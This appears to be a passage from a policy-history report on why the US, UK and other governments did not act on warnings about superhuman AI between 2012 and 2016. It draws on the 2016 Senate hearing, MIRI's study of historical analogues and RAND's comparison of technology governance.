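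OTA would also have needed someone to start the study. If a committee chair had asked for one just after the Toronto team won in October 2012, and it had taken the 18 months that critics complained about, Congress would have had it by the spring of 2014. It would have been useful, because Müller and Bostrom's survey results were available by then, but Congress would not have had to act on it. In Britain, the chief scientific adviser commissioned a chapter on the danger and gave it one paragraph in his own report.

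### The first hearing

On 30 November 2016, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) gives the date. The hearing took place seven weeks after the White House published its report on AI, and almost a year after the end of the period this report covers.

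The Office of Sen. Ted Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* calls the hearing the first in Congress "focused solely on artificial intelligence". The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) is more cautious, saying only that Cruz "thought" it was the first. The claim is plausible if hearings on particular uses of AI, such as driverless cars, don't count, but it rests mainly on the word of Cruz, who chaired the hearing.

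Three of the five witnesses were well placed to explain the longer-term danger. Greg Brockman had co-founded OpenAI, Eric Horvitz had set up the Asilomar panel, and Andrew Moore had spoken about unintended outcomes at a White House workshop. But Cruz opened with economic growth, jobs, privacy and the possibility that China or Russia would take the lead. He mentioned "potential threats" from the technology without saying what they were. According to CRA, members seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation. An earlier hearing would probably have had a similar emphasis, so the lack of one before 2016 is weak evidence that Congress missed a chance to act on the danger.

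### A risk without a department

Markets, cars and weapons each had an office responsible for them, but no office was clearly responsible for artificial intelligence in general. A civil servant who was worried about it had no obvious colleague to tell, and a minister could ignore it without neglecting any duty. Even the GAO had no statutory authority to assess technology. It relied on instructions that Congress attached to yearly spending bills, and the bills for the budget years 2011 to 2014 included none on technology assessment.

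Governments can assign responsibility for a subject quickly when they want to. The White House set up its AI subcommittee in May 2016, without waiting for Congress to pass a law, and published a report that October. It could have done the same in 2013. The lack of a department responsible for AI was therefore more a sign of the subject's low priority than a cause of it. It probably prolonged that low priority, though, because nobody had the job of checking whether the situation had changed.

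### Governments as promoters

The governments assessing the risks also wanted more of the technology. In 2013 the British government set aside £35 million for research centres in robotics and autonomous systems, one of its "eight great technologies". A national strategy, *RAS 2020*, followed in July 2014 and aimed to build an industry through research, test sites, regional clusters and training.

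Japan's *New Robot Strategy*, adopted in February 2015, was more ambitious. It called for ¥100 billion of public and private investment in robots over five years and a domestic market worth ¥2.4 trillion by 2020. China published two plans that year, neither of which had a single overall budget. *Made in China 2025*, published in May, listed robotics among ten priority industries and aimed to have Chinese firms supply 70% of core components and materials by 2025. *Internet Plus*, published in July, listed AI among eleven fields for development.

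The main risk covered in these plans was falling behind. The Japanese plan also dealt with physical safety, since it proposed revising the rules on roads, workplaces and medical devices so that people could use robots more widely. None of the plans covered the risk of people losing control of a very capable machine.

A financial stake in the industry did not necessarily make a government ignore the danger. The Pentagon was eager for more autonomy and still wrote Directive 3000.09 to control it. A department that plans to buy a machine has good reasons to worry about its failures. Promoting the industry may have had a subtler effect, by shaping whose advice governments heard. The experts they consulted for a robotics strategy knew how to build and sell robots. These experts could advise well on safety standards for a factory arm, but their work gave them no reason to raise superhuman AI.

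### How policymakers had handled other dangers

A more general explanation is that governments are bad at preparing for unfamiliar disasters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to test this in 2013 by asking the researcher Jonah Sinick to study how policymakers had dealt with earlier events that resembled the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI). MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarises his findings.

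Sinick and MIRI judged each case by how far it shared six features that they expected AGI to have:

- It may become a major threat at a time that is hard to predict.
- The world may have very little experience of it when it does.
- A good result may require difficult cooperation between countries.
- Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
- Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
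- Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit the whole world.

| Case | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Climate change | Too different to teach much |
| Financial crisis of 2008 | Similar enough to give a small reason for concern |
| Geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids | Far too small |
| Eradication of smallpox | Only somewhat similar |
| Cuban missile crisis, damage to the ozone layer, cyberwarfare | Not studied enough to judge |

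The financial crisis was the most useful case. It hurt a very broad range of people, including many in power, who still failed to foresee and prevent it. Sinick saw two causes that might recur with AI. Several of the main figures were overconfident and neglected unlikely but severe outcomes. Some risks also went unaddressed because no existing agency was responsible for them, which may have encouraged people to think that somebody else would deal with them. This second cause supports the point about missing departments, though Sinick's evidence for it came from finance.

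He also thought the Cuban missile crisis counted against trusting leaders with AI. Even if the chance of all-out nuclear war had been only about 1%, those leaders had run a huge risk with their own lives at stake. He called this a guess that nobody should take too seriously without more research. The study therefore contains very little about nuclear weapons. Nuclear proliferation was on a list of cases to study later, along with recombinant DNA, pandemics and the Iraq War.

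MIRI published after looking at only a few cases and said it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Sinick's view of the financial crisis came from one book, by the economist Alan Blinder.

Another problem with the method is that climate change was set aside partly because its expected damage looked very small beside that of AI. Only someone who already shared MIRI's fears about AI could accept that comparison. The fifth feature raises the same difficulty, because policymakers have a strong personal reason to prevent a disaster only if they expect it to affect them. Sinick himself noted that people who think the risk is small may leave it to others, and most officials in 2013 thought it was small. For them, climate change was perhaps the better comparison, since governments still found it hard to act on it even though there was a strong scientific consensus about its cause by 2001.

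### What RAND's comparison adds

Sinick asked whether leaders cope with danger. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the RAND research institute, compared how people had governed four technologies. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already recommending the rules for them as models for AI, and because the four differed in important ways.

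| Technology | Safety or security risk | Expensive to enter | Physical things to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer found that governments are much better at controlling objects than knowledge. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Inspectors could watch for uranium, test explosions and missiles, but no one could regain control of a design once it had leaked.

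Efforts to control encryption went worse. Encryption belonged almost entirely to governments until the 1970s, when academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop another federal agency from funding such research. It also told an engineers' society that a conference on the subject would break the rules on exporting arms. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the NSA consulted academics in 1979, and they agreed on a limited review of research. The agreement broke down as banks and online shops began to need strong encryption. By the end of the century the government had largely given up its export controls, which had hurt American software firms without keeping encryption from determined foreigners.

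Vermeer wrote about the generative AI of 2024, but his categories can also describe the AI of 2012 to 2015, which looked most like encryption. The Toronto team had published its method openly and needed only two video-game graphics cards. A government that wanted to license such work would have had to police universities, hobbyists and much of the technology industry, with no agreement about what it was trying to prevent. An official who fully believed Bostrom in 2013 would therefore have had good reason to doubt that a binding rule could work. Control became more practical later, when the most capable systems needed large numbers of specialised chips and the American government restricted the export of those chips.

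Genetic engineering is a more encouraging case. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe might cause cancer, though no such accident had happened. Leading researchers voluntarily stopped the riskiest experiments, and in 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists, officials and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar to decide how to continue safely. The American government based its guidelines on their agreement. Vermeer attributes the success to a small research community and a narrow, technical question about safety. When scientists later debated altering human embryos, more people had a stake and the argument was partly ethical, so they could not agree on a moratorium. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes.

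AI researchers had no comparable agreement in 2015. They could all sign a letter saying that machines should do what people want, but LeCun and Russell disagreed about whether there was a serious danger. Government advisers had turned the Asilomar rules into laboratory guidelines, but they could not do the same with what AI researchers agreed on.

The RAND comparison is less helpful for explaining why governments fail to notice a danger. Vermeer counted something as a governance failure only if it resulted from a breach of existing controls, so by that definition a government that never sets any controls cannot fail.

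### Why the warnings were easy to discount

Many of the best-known people who warned about superhuman AI did not build AI. Bostrom was a philosopher, Hawking was a physicist, and Musk ran car and rocket companies. Their fame helped to get the danger mentioned in the first official papers on AI, but it also gave readers a reason to dismiss it. Ulnicane and colleagues report that critics faulted early documents from the White House, the House of Commons and the European Parliament for sometimes relying on Musk and Hawking instead of AI experts.

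Expert status would not have been enough, however. Russell had co-written a standard textbook on AI, and his warnings did not produce a policy either. Sinick's study of the financial crisis gives the harsher example of Brooksley Born, who warned about excessive borrowing in the financial system while she headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator. More powerful officials ignored her despite her expertise and legal mandate.

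The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group that had worried longest about superhuman AI, was not putting much effort into persuading governments. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of an October 2013 meeting between MIRI's leaders and several sympathetic critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said that "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own" and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI would do the work itself. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, asked whether the strategy was aimed at the right people. Yudkowsky answered that MIRI was gathering people more to do research than to influence others. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser had moved from strategy research to technical research at the start of 2013, partly because academics responded better to technical work.

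This was a reasonable use of a small budget, and the technical problems were real. But few people were asking officials to act, so officials had little to respond to. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, by contrast, went to Geneva in 2014 to press for a ban.

Images from fiction probably did less harm than people often suppose. Officials and journalists used them, as Obama did in his *Wired* interview. But governments still came to Geneva to discuss the concerns of campaigners who had put "killer robots" in their name. Diplomats could look past the name because their governments already owned partly automatic weapons. No early version of a superhuman machine existed, so fiction was often the only picture of one that officials had.

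The lack of an AI incident mattered more. People's fear of nuclear war came from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and planners could describe in detail how a war might start and what it would destroy. Vermeer judged that even in 2024, AI catastrophe scenarios lacked that detail and rigour. Beckstead and Ord's chapter, ten years earlier, had even less of both.

### What the weapons and market cases had

Action does not require an incident, however. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, scientists paused their DNA experiments before anyone fell ill, and the Pentagon wrote its directive before any weapon that would have needed senior review under it had caused a disaster. But an incident does seem to speed up the response. After the flash crash of May 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a new trading halt within five weeks.

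In both the market and weapons cases, officials could add a rule to an existing process. Exchanges already had a way to stop trading, so the regulator only had to decide when to halt a single company's shares. The Pentagon already approved every weapon it bought, and the directive added senior reviewers and tests. Diplomats in Geneva had a treaty that allowed new protocols. Officials did not have to agree about the future of artificial intelligence, and they could tell their superiors what the new rule would do the next day.

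Altman's proposals had nothing like this to build on. Regulating superhuman AI would have required a new agency, a definition of the systems it covered, and a test for danger that no scientist could supply. These practical obstacles are a good explanation of why governments did not attempt regulation on that scale, and belief in the danger alone would not have removed them.

Institutional limits explain much less about the smaller requests, because governments already had processes they could build on. Britain had a horizon-scanning programme in which one civil servant could have followed AI. The United States already gave grants for AI research through agencies that knew how to choose projects. It could have matched Musk's $10 million for safety research with less than 1% of its annual spending on unclassified AI research. If officials had believed that the danger deserved even modest preparation,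 they could have taken these steps without a new office or law.
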